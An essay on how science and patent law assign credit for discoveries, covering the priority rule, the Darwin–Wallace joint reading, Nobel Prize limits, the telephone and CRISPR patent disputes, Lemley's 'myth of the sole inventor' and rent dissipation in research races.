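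Strevens later argued that the priority rule strongly encourages scientists to hide their progress until they make a discovery and then to share it. They would all be better off if everyone shared their progress, but each would gain by holding back while the others shared. He concluded that scientists need an agreement to share their work, enforced by their community.

In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) argues that self-interest is often enough to make scientists share their findings, because they can often divide a large discovery into stages and claim credit for each. "Communism" is Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to the whole scientific community. Over 90 percent of scientists recognise this norm, according to surveys Heesen cites.

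Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a problem with two equally difficult stages, each worth 1 unit of credit, and one of them has just finished the first stage. If she publishes it, she earns 1 unit and has an even chance of winning the second, which makes 1.5 on average. If she keeps it secret, she can start on the second stage while her rival is still on the first. In Heesen's model, time already spent on a stage does not bring its completion any closer, so she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, which would earn her 2 units. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage and the two race for the second, which is worth 0.5 to her on average. Secrecy therefore earns her 1.25 on average, so she does better to publish.

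The result changes if most of the credit comes at the end. If the first stage is worth 0.2 and the second 1.8, publishing the first stage brings 1.1 on average and keeping it secret brings at least 1.45. Heesen (2017) proved that if the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty, immediate sharing is the only stable outcome, and anyone who withholds a result does worse.

So the dispute depends partly on how closely credit matches difficulty in practice. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one, and they seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper encouraged other teams. When the final step brings a prize and the earlier ones get little notice, Strevens is probably right.

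### Who counts as first

In Strevens's model, credit automatically goes to the team that wins. But Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that in most cases no central body awards it. Each scientist credits whoever they believe was first, and can credit only people whose work they have heard of.

Rubin and Schneider give the example of the checkerboard model of segregation, a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods divide. Economists and sociologists usually name it after Thomas Schelling, who wrote an accessible book about it. James Sakoda had developed a more general version in his dissertation some twenty years earlier, and published it in the same journal as Schelling, one issue before him. Biologists likewise call the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes Ernst Mayr's, even in an article that mentions a version from the 1930s.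 Nobody need have behaved badly in either case, since people cited the name they knew and later readers copied them.

Rubin and Schneider then modelled scientists who all follow the priority rule sincerely but learn of discoveries through a social network. Even without prejudice or differences in skill, credit could accumulate with people who were already well connected, while members of marginalised groups lost out when they made the same discovery. This also matters for Strevens's argument about consequences, because scientists who expect others to get the credit have less reason to choose the projects that the priority rule is supposed to steer them towards. His simpler assumption, that the first discoverer gets the credit, is more realistic when a whole field is watching the race.

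In his 1968 article *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton described a related bias, in which an eminent scientist receives more recognition than an unknown one for similar work. He named it after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. His evidence came largely from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. When he reprinted the article in 1973, Merton wrote that he had used so much of her material that it should have appeared under both their names.

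Even the eminent scientists who benefit from the Matthew effect regard it as a fault in how science gives credit. In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, Strevens (2006) instead explains the effect in a way that makes it a fair allocation of credit. One could argue along those lines that colleagues trust a result sooner when a well-known scientist reports it, so that scientist's paper does more good. But then part of the reward would be for the reputation the scientist had before the race.

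Merton also thought that a larger version of this effect concentrates money and talent in a few places. Laboratories therefore enter races with unequal resources. In Heesen's model, a scientist's chance of finishing a stage first is their speed divided by the combined speed of everyone working on it. A laboratory twice as fast as its only rival would win two races out of three, and if the credit brought grants and students that made it three times as fast, it would win three out of four. Stein (2021) reports evidence from structural biology that rewards for priority reinforce inequality of attention.

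A defender could reply that it is efficient to give the most equipment to the people most likely to succeed. That may be true of equipment, but a prize for coming first does little to encourage a laboratory that has almost no chance of winning it.

### A useful rule and a deserved reward

Even if the priority rule can be defended against all these objections, it may still reward people who do not merit what they receive. In Kitcher's model, everyone using the successful method has the same chance of winning the prize, so nothing about the winner distinguishes him or her from the others who used it. The prize still spreads the chemists across methods and raises the community's chance of success from 59 to 76 percent.

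The five chemists who build models receive the least reward relative to their contribution. Their choice of the less promising method makes the community more successful than if everyone used X-rays, but they receive nothing in four cases out of five.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues' reason for giving the runner-up nothing is also practical. An honest runner-up who was a day behind loses the credit because other people might lie. If better records solve that problem, the reason no longer applies.

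Strevens connected the priority rule with fairness. He saw it as one case of a general practice in which society rewards people according to the benefit they bring, so a second discovery of the same thing, which brings almost none, earns almost nothing. This view goes beyond the incentive argument because it assumes that people deserve rewards in proportion to the benefits they bring. It also credits the winner with the whole value of the discovery, however short the lead.

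The incentive argument doesn't depend on either assumption, but it supports the priority rule only if no other rule would produce the same discoveries at lower cost.

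## Ways of sharing credit

Scientists sometimes share the credit among rivals instead of picking a winner. Somebody then has to decide who gets a share, how much, and on what evidence.

### Two authors at the Linnean Society

In February 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace was collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia when he thought of natural selection, the theory that species change because the individuals best suited to their surroundings survive and reproduce. He sent an essay about it to Charles Darwin, who had had the same idea in 1838 and was writing a long book about it. Wallace asked Darwin to pass the essay to the geologist Charles Lyell if it seemed new and interesting enough.

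The essay reached Darwin on 18 June 1858. In a letter to Lyell of 25 June, Darwin wrote that he had set out everything in it more fully in a sketch copied in 1844, which the botanist Joseph Hooker had read. He had also sent a summary of his views to Asa Gray, an American botanist, about a year earlier, so he could prove that he had taken nothing from Wallace. He now wanted to publish a short account but doubted that he could do so honourably. In a second letter, dated 26 June, he argued against publishing. Before Wallace confided in him, he had not meant to publish a summary, and doing so now would stop Wallace from publishing first. He asked Lyell to judge the matter as a Lord Chancellor, the head of the English judiciary, would.

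Two of Darwin's friends, Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker, decided how he and Wallace would share credit for natural selection. The Linnean Society, a London society of naturalists, had postponed a June meeting because a former president had died, and Lyell and Hooker used the extra meeting on 1 July 1858 to present both men's work. Members heard extracts from Darwin's 1844 manuscript, then part of his letter to Asa Gray, and finally Wallace's essay, with neither author present. In their covering letter, Lyell and Hooker explained that the papers were in order of date and that both men could fairly claim to be original thinkers. Darwin told Hooker in a letter of 13 July that he had expected his own material to be only an appendix to Wallace's paper.

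Hooker and Lyell took some of their dates from notes Darwin had written on his own papers, and two were wrong. They dated his first sketch to 1839, but the editors of his correspondence have found none earlier than 1842. They also dated the letter to Gray a month too late. Neither mistake changes who came first, since 1842 is still sixteen years before Wallace's essay.

Lyell and Hooker made a more serious error in writing that both authors had "unreservedly placed their papers in our hands". Darwin had done so, but nobody had asked Wallace. Asking him would have taken months. Darwin forwarded Hooker's explanation to him on 13 July 1858, Wallace answered on 6 October, and his answer seems to have reached Darwin in January 1859.

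In his reply to Hooker, Wallace thanked both men and called himself "a favoured party". He wrote that people too often gave all the merit to the first discoverer and little or none to someone who had independently reached the same result a few years or a few hours later. He would have been sorry to see his essay appear without Darwin's earlier work. But in 1869 he told the German zoologist A. B. Meyer that the essay had been printed without his knowledge and without his correcting the proofs, and that he wanted this known.

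The Linnean Society gave Wallace a medal on the fiftieth anniversary of the joint reading of his and Darwin's papers. In his *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal* (1909), he said he could not have complained if people had divided the credit by the time each man had spent on the theory, "as 20 years is to one week". That ratio, 1,040 to 1, would give Wallace less than 0.1% of the credit. He also said that people deserve praise only for what they do with their ideas, because having ideas is not voluntary. He therefore accepted the medal for his later work in explaining and extending the theory.

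### Whether Wallace was treated fairly

Historians have argued over whether Darwin took ideas from Wallace, and over whether Darwin's friends should have published Wallace's essay without asking him. Arnold Brackman (1980) and John Brooks (1984) wrote books accusing Darwin of dishonesty. Van Wyhe (2020), in *A.R. Wallace in the light of historical method*, replies that the mail connections from Ternate, the island where Wallace wrote the essay, fit the date Darwin gave for receiving it. Davies (2013) disputes the accepted account. But George Beccaloni, a curator at the Natural History Museum in London who sides with Wallace on the question of permission, says that no serious scholar has believed the charge of theft for some time.

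The argument about permission is harder to settle. The philosopher James Rachels, in *Darwin's moral lapse* (1986), concluded that good men had treated another good man "disgracefully". Beccaloni made a similar case in the comments on Mayer's *Darwin did not cheat Wallace out of his rightful place in history* (2013). He asked how scientists would feel if a colleague published a manuscript they had sent him without their permission, placed after material showing that he had thought of the idea first. He also thought that publishing Wallace's manuscript without permission broke the copyright law of the time. He didn't think Wallace's gratitude settled the matter, since people can forgive others who have wronged them.

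Van Wyhe answers that the conventions of the day allowed a recipient to publish an essay unless its author had marked it private. Another commenter pointed out that learned societies had read and printed letters that Wallace sent to his agent. Beccaloni thinks a scientific manuscript is different from a letter, and knows of no similar case. Hooker and Lyell's letter supports Beccaloni, because they wrote that Darwin had proposed to obtain Wallace's consent. It is hard to see why he would have done so if everyone thought consent unnecessary.

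Van Wyhe's better argument about the result is that Victorian scientists recognised at least three kinds of priority, for being the first to think of an idea, the first to share it with colleagues, and the first to publish it. Darwin already had the first two, and the joint reading gave both men the third. Beccaloni gives more weight to publication. He told The Independent that if Wallace had sent the essay straight to a journal, natural selection would have been Wallace's discovery.

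Wallace's satisfaction is some evidence that the division was fair. In 1858 he had a reason to be gracious, because he expected eminent men to help him when he came home, as he told his mother. But he still gave Darwin most of the credit fifty years later, when Darwin and Lyell were dead and he had little to gain by it. Hooker and Lyell probably reached an acceptable result by a poor procedure.

The equal billing did not make the two men equally famous. Few people read the joint papers. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in November 1859, and van Wyhe credits it with persuading scientists around the world, and much of the reading public, within about two decades. Wallace called his own book on the subject *Darwinism*, and according to *Darwin and Wallace at Burlington House* (2013) he always considered Darwin at least first among equals. The 1858 settlement covered priority for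 the idea, but most of Darwin's later fame came from the evidence and argument in his book.

The settlement also left out two men with earlier publications. The blogger Dynomight (2023), in *Winner take all science*, notes that William Charles Wells had anticipated natural selection in 1813 and Patrick Matthew in 1831, and that Darwin acknowledged both in later editions. Wallace thought such forerunners knew too little about species to see how much the idea explained. That may justify giving them less credit, but their claims played no part in Hooker and Lyell's decision in 1858.

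### The Nobel limit of three

The institutions that award the Nobel Prizes usually decide years after a discovery, when they know which results have lasted. They ask experts to nominate candidates and then choose among them. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, no more than three people can share a prize.

The 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics was for the Higgs mechanism, which three papers in *Physical Review Letters* had described in 1964. Robert Brout and François Englert published theirs on 31 August, Peter Higgs on 19 October, and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble on 16 November. In 2012 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle the theory predicts, and the next year the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the prize to Englert and Higgs.

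Brout had died in 2011, and the rules generally exclude people who have died. That left one place for the three physicists who wrote the last paper, so the academy could not have honoured all of them. Its records stay closed for fifty years, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether this influenced the choice. The academy may have thought that the earlier papers deserved more. But if Brout had lived, he, Englert and Higgs would have filled all three places. The American Physical Society, which was not limited to three winners, gave all six physicists its Sakurai Prize in 2010.

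Suppose a prize consists of 90 units of money and a title worth 210 to anyone who holds it. If only the first person wins, that person gets 300 and the second gets nothing. If the first three share it, each gets the title and 30 in money, or 240 in all, and the fourth gets nothing. Sharing moves the sharp cut-off from second place to fourth, but the person just below it still misses out on 240. If the prize were only money, the fourth person would miss out on 30, compared with 90 for the second person when there is a single winner.

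It is also hard to say who is fourth when three authors finish a paper together, because none of them arrived before the others. A committee with one place left must rank them by some other standard, such as what each contributed or did later.

The 1923 Nobel Prize in medicine shows that a limit on the number of winners is only part of the problem. It went to Frederick Banting and John Macleod for discovering insulin, the hormone that made diabetes treatable. Banting had proposed the experiments, and Macleod ran the Toronto laboratory where they took place. Charles Best, a student, had carried out the early experiments with Banting, and the biochemist James Collip had purified the extract enough to give to patients. Banting was angry that Best had been left out and gave him half of his prize money, and Macleod then gave half of his to Collip.

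Frederick Banting and John Macleod, who won the 1923 Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, shared their prize money with Charles Best and James Collip. Each of the four ended up with a quarter, but only Banting and Macleod were laureates, although the prize could have gone to three people. The 2020 chemistry prize for CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, also went to two people although others had a claim. The insulin laureates' gifts did not help people outside their Toronto team. Before that team published anything, the Romanian physiologist Nicolae Paulescu had published experiments showing that a pancreatic extract lowered blood sugar in dogs, but he received nothing from the committee or the winners.

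### Publishing back to back

Rival teams can also arrange for a journal to publish their papers at the same time, one after the other. The teams and an editor settle the matter without a committee, and each team keeps full credit for its own paper. Readers then decide how much attention each paper deserves.

On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the discovery of the same particle. Kim and colleagues use it as an example of simultaneous discovery. The two papers cited each other and appeared in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters*, the second starting on the page where the first ended. Ting's team named the particle J and Richter's named it ψ, and physicists now call it the J/ψ. Richter and Ting shared the 1976 Nobel Prize in physics equally.

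A third team, at Frascati in Italy, found the particle within days of hearing the news, and its paper came next in the same issue. Its members did not share the prize. They were fast followers, because they already knew what energy to search at. A later reader could not have seen this difference between the second paper and the third from the order of printing alone.

Honest citation can also reduce a team's credit if an institution measures credit by the disruption index. Higgs's 1964 paper cites the one by Brout and Englert, and Kim and colleagues calculated that this reference moves it from the top 1.3 percent of papers to the bottom 0.1 percent. Brout and Englert did not cite Higgs, and their paper stays in the top 3 percent.

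Teams can agree to share credit only if they know about each other and are willing to disclose their progress. The team that is ahead also needs a reason to wait. If neither knows who is ahead and each has an even chance of winning, an equal split gives both the same average reward as racing, with less risk. Once a team discovers that it is ahead, it can expect more from publishing alone, so the best time to agree is before either side has shown its results. A later agreement depends on trust and can let the slower team learn from the faster one. The 2026 dispute over the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also included an offer of a joint release.

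In structural biology, the leading team may lose little by waiting. In Hill and Stein's data, the winning paper gets 56 of every 100 citations to the pair, so a leader who agreed to an equal split would lose 6 if the total stayed the same. Scoop protection achieves part of the same result without the leader's consent.

### What sharing does to the race

Sharing a fixed prize makes research less risky and takes away much of the reason to hurry. Suppose a prize is worth 1,000 and each laboratory must spend 300 to compete for it. If all the laboratories are equally good and certain to finish, each one's average reward is 1,000 divided by the number competing, whether the first takes everything or all of them share. Three laboratories can cover their costs, since each expects 333, but with a fourth each would expect only 250. Sharing doesn't change how many laboratories enter, unless the lower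 risk makes some more willing to compete.

The outcome changes if one laboratory is stronger. Suppose both are still certain to finish, but A would come first 80 percent of the time. Under winner-take-all, A would expect 800 and B only 200, which is less than the 300 B would spend, so B stays out. If they share equally, both expect 500 and both enter. Society then spends 600 on a result that A would have produced alone for 300. If A might fail, though, B's entry makes a result more likely, and the extra 300 may be worthwhile.

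A laboratory that is sure of a half share has no reason to cut corners to finish a week earlier. But somebody must decide how late a runner-up can be and still qualify. If the limit is three months, a team that expects to finish in about three months has a strong reason to rush, because it would get nothing if it missed the date by a day. Like the Nobel limit on the number of winners, this rule has a cut-off, but the cut-off is a date.

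Dynomight also raises the worry that giving equal credit for independent discoveries would attract more people to problems that are already crowded. The calculation above shows when this is likely. Under a fixed prize, each new laboratory reduces the average reward for the others, which eventually discourages entry. If every laboratory that finished received the full 1,000, a tenth would have as much reason to enter as the second, unless the growing number of winners made each one's credit worth less.

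Whether sharing credit leaves each person with less depends on what people mean by credit. Money has to be divided, and Best's share of the insulin money came out of Banting's. Recognition for a discovery can be shared without reducing anyone's part. Saying that Wallace thought of natural selection independently takes nothing from Darwin, who did the same. A writer in *Skeptic* magazine objects on similar grounds to treating priority as a zero-sum game.

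The jobs and attention that credit helps a scientist obtain are limited. A university with one post can't appoint both discoverers, and readers who remember only one name will usually remember the more famous one. An institution can recognise two people in full, as the Linnean Society tried to do, but it can't make everyone else give them equal attention.

Several people can each hold a title such as Nobel laureate in full, but it is worth more when few people hold it. This is the best defence of a limit like the Nobel's, which allows at most three people to share a prize. The defence is weak in a single case such as the Higgs mechanism, because more than 200 people have won the physics prize, and adding Guralnik, Hagen and Kibble would have increased their number by less than 2 percent. It is a stronger argument for having some limit, because thousands of people worked on the CERN experiments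 that found the Higgs boson.

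## How patent law picks one winner

An inventor who loses a race for a patent can lose the right to use his or her own invention, whereas a scientist who loses a priority race can still use the discovery, teach it and build on it. Suppose, in the example of the two laboratories, that B finishes three weeks after A, and A holds the patent. B has spent 300 and developed a working invention independently. A can still ask a court to stop B from making, using or selling it until the patent runs out, normally twenty years after A applied. B can redesign the invention so that it falls outside the patent, buy a licence at whatever price A will accept, or give up.

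The law makes some exceptions, such as for firms that were already using an invention commercially well before somebody else applied to patent it. But the United States has no general defence for people who invented the same thing independently. Lemley (2011) reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. The range comes from his earlier work with Christopher Cotropia on how often patent holders allege or prove copying. The figure suggests that most patent suits have little to do with copying, but it doesn't measure close races, because a defendant whom nobody accuses of copying may still have learned something from the patent holder's product or may have come up with the invention ten years later.

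### First to invent and first to file

While the United States gave patents to the first to invent, nearly every other country gave them to the first to file an application.

American law divided inventing into two stages. Conception meant forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Reduction to practice meant making it work, or filing an application that described it fully enough for others to make it. The first person to reduce an invention to practice normally won, but a slower rival could win by proving that he or she had conceived it earlier and worked on it with reasonable diligence until it was finished.

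If two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office could declare an interference, a proceeding to determine who had invented it first. The evidence came mostly from notebooks, letters and witnesses. The law firm Knobbe Martens warns in *One Battle After Another* that inventors' own documents sometimes damage their case.

Suppose Ann thinks of an invention in January, works on it steadily, finishes in September and applies for a patent in October. Ben thinks of it in March, finishes in June and applies in July. Under the old American rule Ann wins, although Ben finished three months before her. If she had put the idea aside from February to August, Ben would win. Under a first-to-file rule Ben wins in both cases, and no one has to examine records of when each of them did the work.

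Now suppose Ben describes the invention in a journal in June, a month before he applies. In Europe neither of them gets a patent, because an invention must be new on the day of filing and Ben's article has already made it public. In the United States, an inventor's own publications in the year before filing don't count against the application, so Ben could still get a patent there. Scientists who publish quickly to get credit for a discovery can therefore lose the patent in much of the world.

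The America Invents Act of 2011 moved the United States to a first-to-file rule for applications filed from 16 March 2013. An applicant can still challenge a rival who took the idea from them. Interferences continue only for older applications. The change made it cheaper to identify a winner but gave inventors a reason to file early, perhaps before the invention works.

### The telephone

Inventors could file too early under the old rule as well. When Bell applied for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, he had not yet transmitted intelligible speech. On the same day, a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was still working on something. If somebody else then applied to patent the same thing, the patent office would tell the caveat's owner, who could contest the claim.

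Bell's application described an improvement in telegraphy that would make an electric current rise and fall in the same pattern as the sound waves of a voice. Others had already built much of the necessary equipment. Philipp Reis had made a transmitter in 1860, and Bell testified that Hermann von Helmholtz's apparatus for producing vowel sounds had prompted his own experiments. Lemley thinks Bell's real contribution was deciding to vary the strength of the current, though Thomas Edison was working on that too.

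Nobody has settled whose papers arrived first. The Patent Office's cash book lists Bell's fee fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth. Gray's supporters later said that his lawyer had come first thing in the morning, and that his caveat lay in a basket while Bell's lawyer insisted that Bell's fee be entered at once. The cash book gives the order in which clerks recorded the fees, which may not be the order in which the papers arrived.

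The order of arrival should not have mattered under a first-to-invent rule, but a caveat protected its owner only against later applications. The examiner, Zenas Wilber, at first suspended Bell's application because of Gray's caveat. Bell's lawyers objected, and the office decided from the cash book that Bell's application had arrived first. Bell received his patent on 7 March without having to prove in an interference proceeding that he had invented the telephone before Gray.

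A more serious suspicion concerns what Bell learned from Wilber. Bell visited him in Washington before the patent was granted, and later acknowledged that Wilber had pointed out which paragraph of Bell's application conflicted with Gray's caveat. On 10 March Bell spoke to his assistant Thomas Watson through a transmitter with a wire dipping into liquid, similar to the one in the caveat. In 1886 Wilber swore that he had shown Bell the caveat itself and that Bell had given him $100. Bell denied it under oath.

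Wilber's affidavit is weak evidence, because he had earlier sworn that nothing improper took place. He also described himself as an alcoholic who owed money to one of Bell's lawyers. The telephones Bell sold used a different kind of transmitter. The visit and the conversation are well documented, but the bribe claim depends on Wilber's word.

Gray eventually applied for a patent on his transmitter. Histories of the dispute quote a Patent Office finding that he was undoubtedly the first to conceive it, but lost his claim by doing nothing to complete it until others had shown it was useful. Ann in the example would have been in the same position if she had put her idea aside.

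The telegraph company Western Union bought the telephone rights of Gray and Edison and went into business against Bell's company, which sued. Under a settlement in November 1879, Western Union handed over its telephone network and left the business in return for 20 percent of the telephone rental income while the patents lasted. In court, Bell's company would have won everything or nothing, but it preferred to give up a fifth of the rental income to be rid of its strongest opponent.

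Antonio Meucci, an Italian immigrant on Staten Island, had filed a caveat for a "sound telegraph" in December 1871. He let it lapse in 1874, when renewing it would have cost $10. In 2002 the United States House of Representatives passed a resolution honouring him, which overstated the case by claiming that Bell could not have received a patent if Meucci had paid. A live caveat would have entitled Meucci to a hearing, where he would have had to show that he had invented an electrical telephone. A federal judge ruled in 1887 that his device carried sound mechanically, like a string stretched between two cans. His defenders say that he was poor, spoke little English and lost his models, which may explain why he could not prove more.

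The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888 by four votes to three. The dissenters sided with Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, not with Gray or Meucci. They called the evidence that Drawbaugh had built a telephone before Bell "overwhelming". The majority ruled that Bell did not need a working telephone when he applied, as long as his application explained the method well enough for others to use it. They also rejected the charge that his lawyers had taken material from Gray's caveat.

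They let Bell claim any device that transmitted speech using this varying current. According to Lemley, Gray's receiver worked better than Bell's, but a better telephone that used the same principle still infringed the patent. Christopher Beauchamp, a legal historian who studied the lawsuits, traces much of Bell's reputation as the telephone's sole inventor to them. Lemley attributes that reputation as much to Bell's victories in court and in the market as to his laboratory work.

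### CRISPR and the date of an idea

Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing. But in interference proceedings, the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board has awarded priority for the technique's most valuable use to the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard.

Bacteria use CRISPR systems to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. RNA molecules guide a protein called Cas9 to the right place, where it makes the cut. Doudna and Charpentier's team joined two of these molecules into a single guide, which made the system easier to aim, and used it to cut DNA in a test tube. The patent dispute is about who first made this single-guide system work in eukaryotic cells, such as those of animals and plants.

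Judge Reyna's opinion in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025) sets out the two sides' accounts of 2012.

| 2012 | Doudna and Charpentier's side | Feng Zhang at the Broad Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Martin Jinek describes the system and experiments for animal cells in his notebook | |
| 25 May | Files its first patent application | |
| June | Presents the single guide at a conference and in *Science* | Learns of it on 26 June and plans tests |
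| July | First test in fish embryos fails | Edits mouse cells and repeats the result by 31 July |
| August | Promising signs in one of about 30 fish embryos, and in human cells | |
| 5 October | | Submits his results to *Science* |
| 10 October | Another attempt in human cells fails | |
| 29 October | Reports successful editing in human cells | |

The board accepted that Zhang had succeeded by 5 October, 24 days before the other side succeeded in human cells. But he was not working independently. His plans used the single guide that Jinek and colleagues had designed, together with a version of Cas9 and delivery techniques that he says he had developed himself. Zhang heard about the guide from Luciano Marraffini, who was also reviewing the *Science* paper. The Broad Institute says that Marraffini had learned of it at the conference, not from the manuscript.

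An earlier interference, which began in 2016, ended without a winner. The Patent Office's board held that editing eukaryotic cells was a separate invention from the general method, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in 2018. According to Sherkow's *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (2025), a new examiner then granted Doudna and Charpentier's side a patent covering every kind of cell. The overlap led to a second interference in 2019.

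This time the question was whether Jinek's notebook entry of 1 March counted as conception. If it did, his side could win despite finishing later. In 2022 the board ruled that it did not, citing months of failed experiments and emails in which the scientists called their results "disappointing". The Federal Circuit sent the case back in May 2025. It held that inventors can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work, and that the board should have asked whether the scientists had to change their idea or needed only routine methods to carry it out. Five outside laboratories had reported success between July and December 2012, which suggested that the idea was already complete.

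Sherkow, a law professor, thinks the court confused what was in the inventors' minds with what people could do in a laboratory. He objects in Shapiro's *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites 'Conception' Debate* that if inventors doubted an idea and others got it to work, "maybe others invented your invention". Noonan, also quoted there, thinks the court was right to consider the others' success because it helps to show whether the public disclosure had supplied the crucial step.

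The board ruled for the Broad Institute again on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Harvard, MIT Again Win Right to CRISPR Tech Over Nobel Laureates* (2026) reports that the board found some but not all of the necessary concepts in the notebook entry and the application that followed it. The board gave little weight to the outside laboratories because some had special expertise in eukaryotic cells, which an ordinary researcher would lack. Doudna and Charpentier's side gave notice of another appeal in May, according to Mondaq's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority In CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. Even a final victory might not settle who owns the rights, because two more interferences, involving the companies ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, are waiting for this one to finish. The law firm WSGR expects it could take several more years.

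Sherkow thinks that if the two sides had filed a year later, under the new rule, both would probably have had their patents by now, and courts would have narrowed them in later lawsuits. The Nobel laureates might not have done better, though. They filed first, but the board found that their application of May 2012 did not adequately describe an invention that worked in eukaryotic cells, and under a first-to-file rule an application gets priority only for what it describes.

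The Nobel committee and the patent board did not contradict each other, since the prize was for developing the method and the interference was about a particular use of it. Missing out on the prize did not stop Zhang from continuing his research, but losing the interference meant that CRISPR Therapeutics, a company on the laureates' side, needed a licence to the Broad Institute's patents for Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment.

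### Lemley and his critics

CRISPR seems to fit the pattern Lemley found among celebrated inventions, nearly all of which had rival inventors at about the same time. Patent law is supposed to reward only inventions that would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The usual reason is that ordinary researchers will produce obvious inventions anyway, so a monopoly on them would raise prices and hinder later inventors without any benefit. Yet, as Lemley recounts, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce independently invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other, and Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the jet engine at roughly the same time.

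Most of the exceptions Lemley found were accidents, such as vulcanised rubber. The photocopier was the one clear case of a deliberate invention whose inventor had no close rival. Lemley reasoned that if patents are only for inventions that others could not have made, the law should refuse them for most of the important inventions in history.

Lemley found the other usual justifications for patents no better. Some scholars think an early patent helps by letting one company organise further research, but this makes little sense if several companies are about to reach the same point. Others think patents encourage firms to turn inventions into products, but he concluded that most first inventors are bad at this and delay people who are better at it. He also doubted that engineers learn much from reading patents, which weakens the idea that inventors receive patents in exchange for disclosure.

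In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked Lemley's history. Lemley had written that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented and patented the incandescent light bulb before Edison. His critics pointed out that the Supreme Court decision he cited had upheld a ruling that Sawyer and Man's patent was invalid, and that Edison's lamp lasted about a hundred times longer than theirs. Lemley had also described the Wright brothers and Glenn Curtiss as racing to achieve powered flight. But the Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903, and Curtiss first approached the field in May 1906, when he tried to sell them engines.

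They also objected more generally that patent examiners already reject obvious inventions, and that if near-simultaneous invention were common, there would be many more interferences. Patent Office figures show very few. They argued that Lemley had found so many ties because he used "invention" loosely, while patent law defines each invention precisely in the numbered claims at the end of a patent.

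Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* that his paper discussed 33 inventions and his critics had examined only four. He said they had not disputed his accounts of the telephone, the telegraph or the computer, and had ignored Joseph Swan, who had a competing light bulb in England. He said he had never denied that Edison and the Wrights made important contributions, but had argued that they built on other people's work, often at about the same time as less famous inventors.

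Howells and Katznelson answered, again on IPWatchdog, that they had found serious errors in all four cases they checked, so nobody should trust the other 29. They also complained that Lemley's revised draft still implied that Alexander Fleming held patent rights over penicillin, which he never did.

The critics were right about Curtiss and penicillin, and Lemley was right about Swan. The four cases the critics chose are a poor guide to the rest, and a list of famous inventions is an equally poor guide to ordinary patents. The rarity of interferences is weak evidence against Lemley, because beaten inventors seldom apply for patents.

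The argument about definitions is harder to settle. Two people will rarely have made the same invention under the narrowest description, but they often will have under a broad one such as "the telephone". It seems fair to use the same description to decide whether a rival made the same invention and whether the rival infringes the patent. Bell's claim covered every telephone that used a varying current to carry speech, so anyone who independently thought of such a telephone should count as having invented what he owned. Otherwise, patent holders could use a narrow description when they apply and a broad one when they sue.

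Lemley did not want to abolish patents. He thought the best remaining defence of them was that they make rivals race. A company may work faster because it fears that a competitor will patent the invention first and shut it out, and it has this fear only if a competitor is close behind. If this theory is right, patents are useful because of the same threat to the runner-up that makes them look unfair. Lemley admitted that the historical evidence for the theory was uneven, and that it needed more research before anyone changed the law to fit it.

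## How races waste the prize

Lemley's remaining defence of patents was that they make rivals race. But racing costs money, and in the simplest models the competitors spend most of the prize's value trying to win it. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the loss of a prize's value through competitors' spending and haste.

### Spending to beat a rival

In the example of the two laboratories, each had to spend 300, but rivals can usually choose how much to spend, and spending more improves their chances. In the simplest model, called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends 200 while the others spend a combined 600 has a 25 percent chance.

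Let V be the prize, x one rival's spending and Y the spending of all the others. On average, that rival gains

V × x / (x + Y) − x

It should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If the n rivals are all alike, they all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Each therefore spends

x = (n − 1)V / n²

and together they spend (n − 1)V / n. With a prize of 1,000, the results are as follows.

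| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

Two rivals who agreed to spend only 1 each would have the same even chances and would together keep nearly the whole prize. But either could then raise its spending to about 31 and have a 97 percent chance of winning, so the agreement would not last unless somebody enforced it.

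How much of this spending is wasted depends on what it buys. Lobbying for a licence that the government will grant to somebody anyway produces nothing useful. Laboratories produce research, which may bring the result sooner, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

Real competitors may also spend more than theory predicts, as people often do in the experiments reviewed in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows that rational rivals' total spending never exceeds the prize on average, but that it can in a particular contest. If the highest spender always wins, two rivals together spend more than the prize half of the time.

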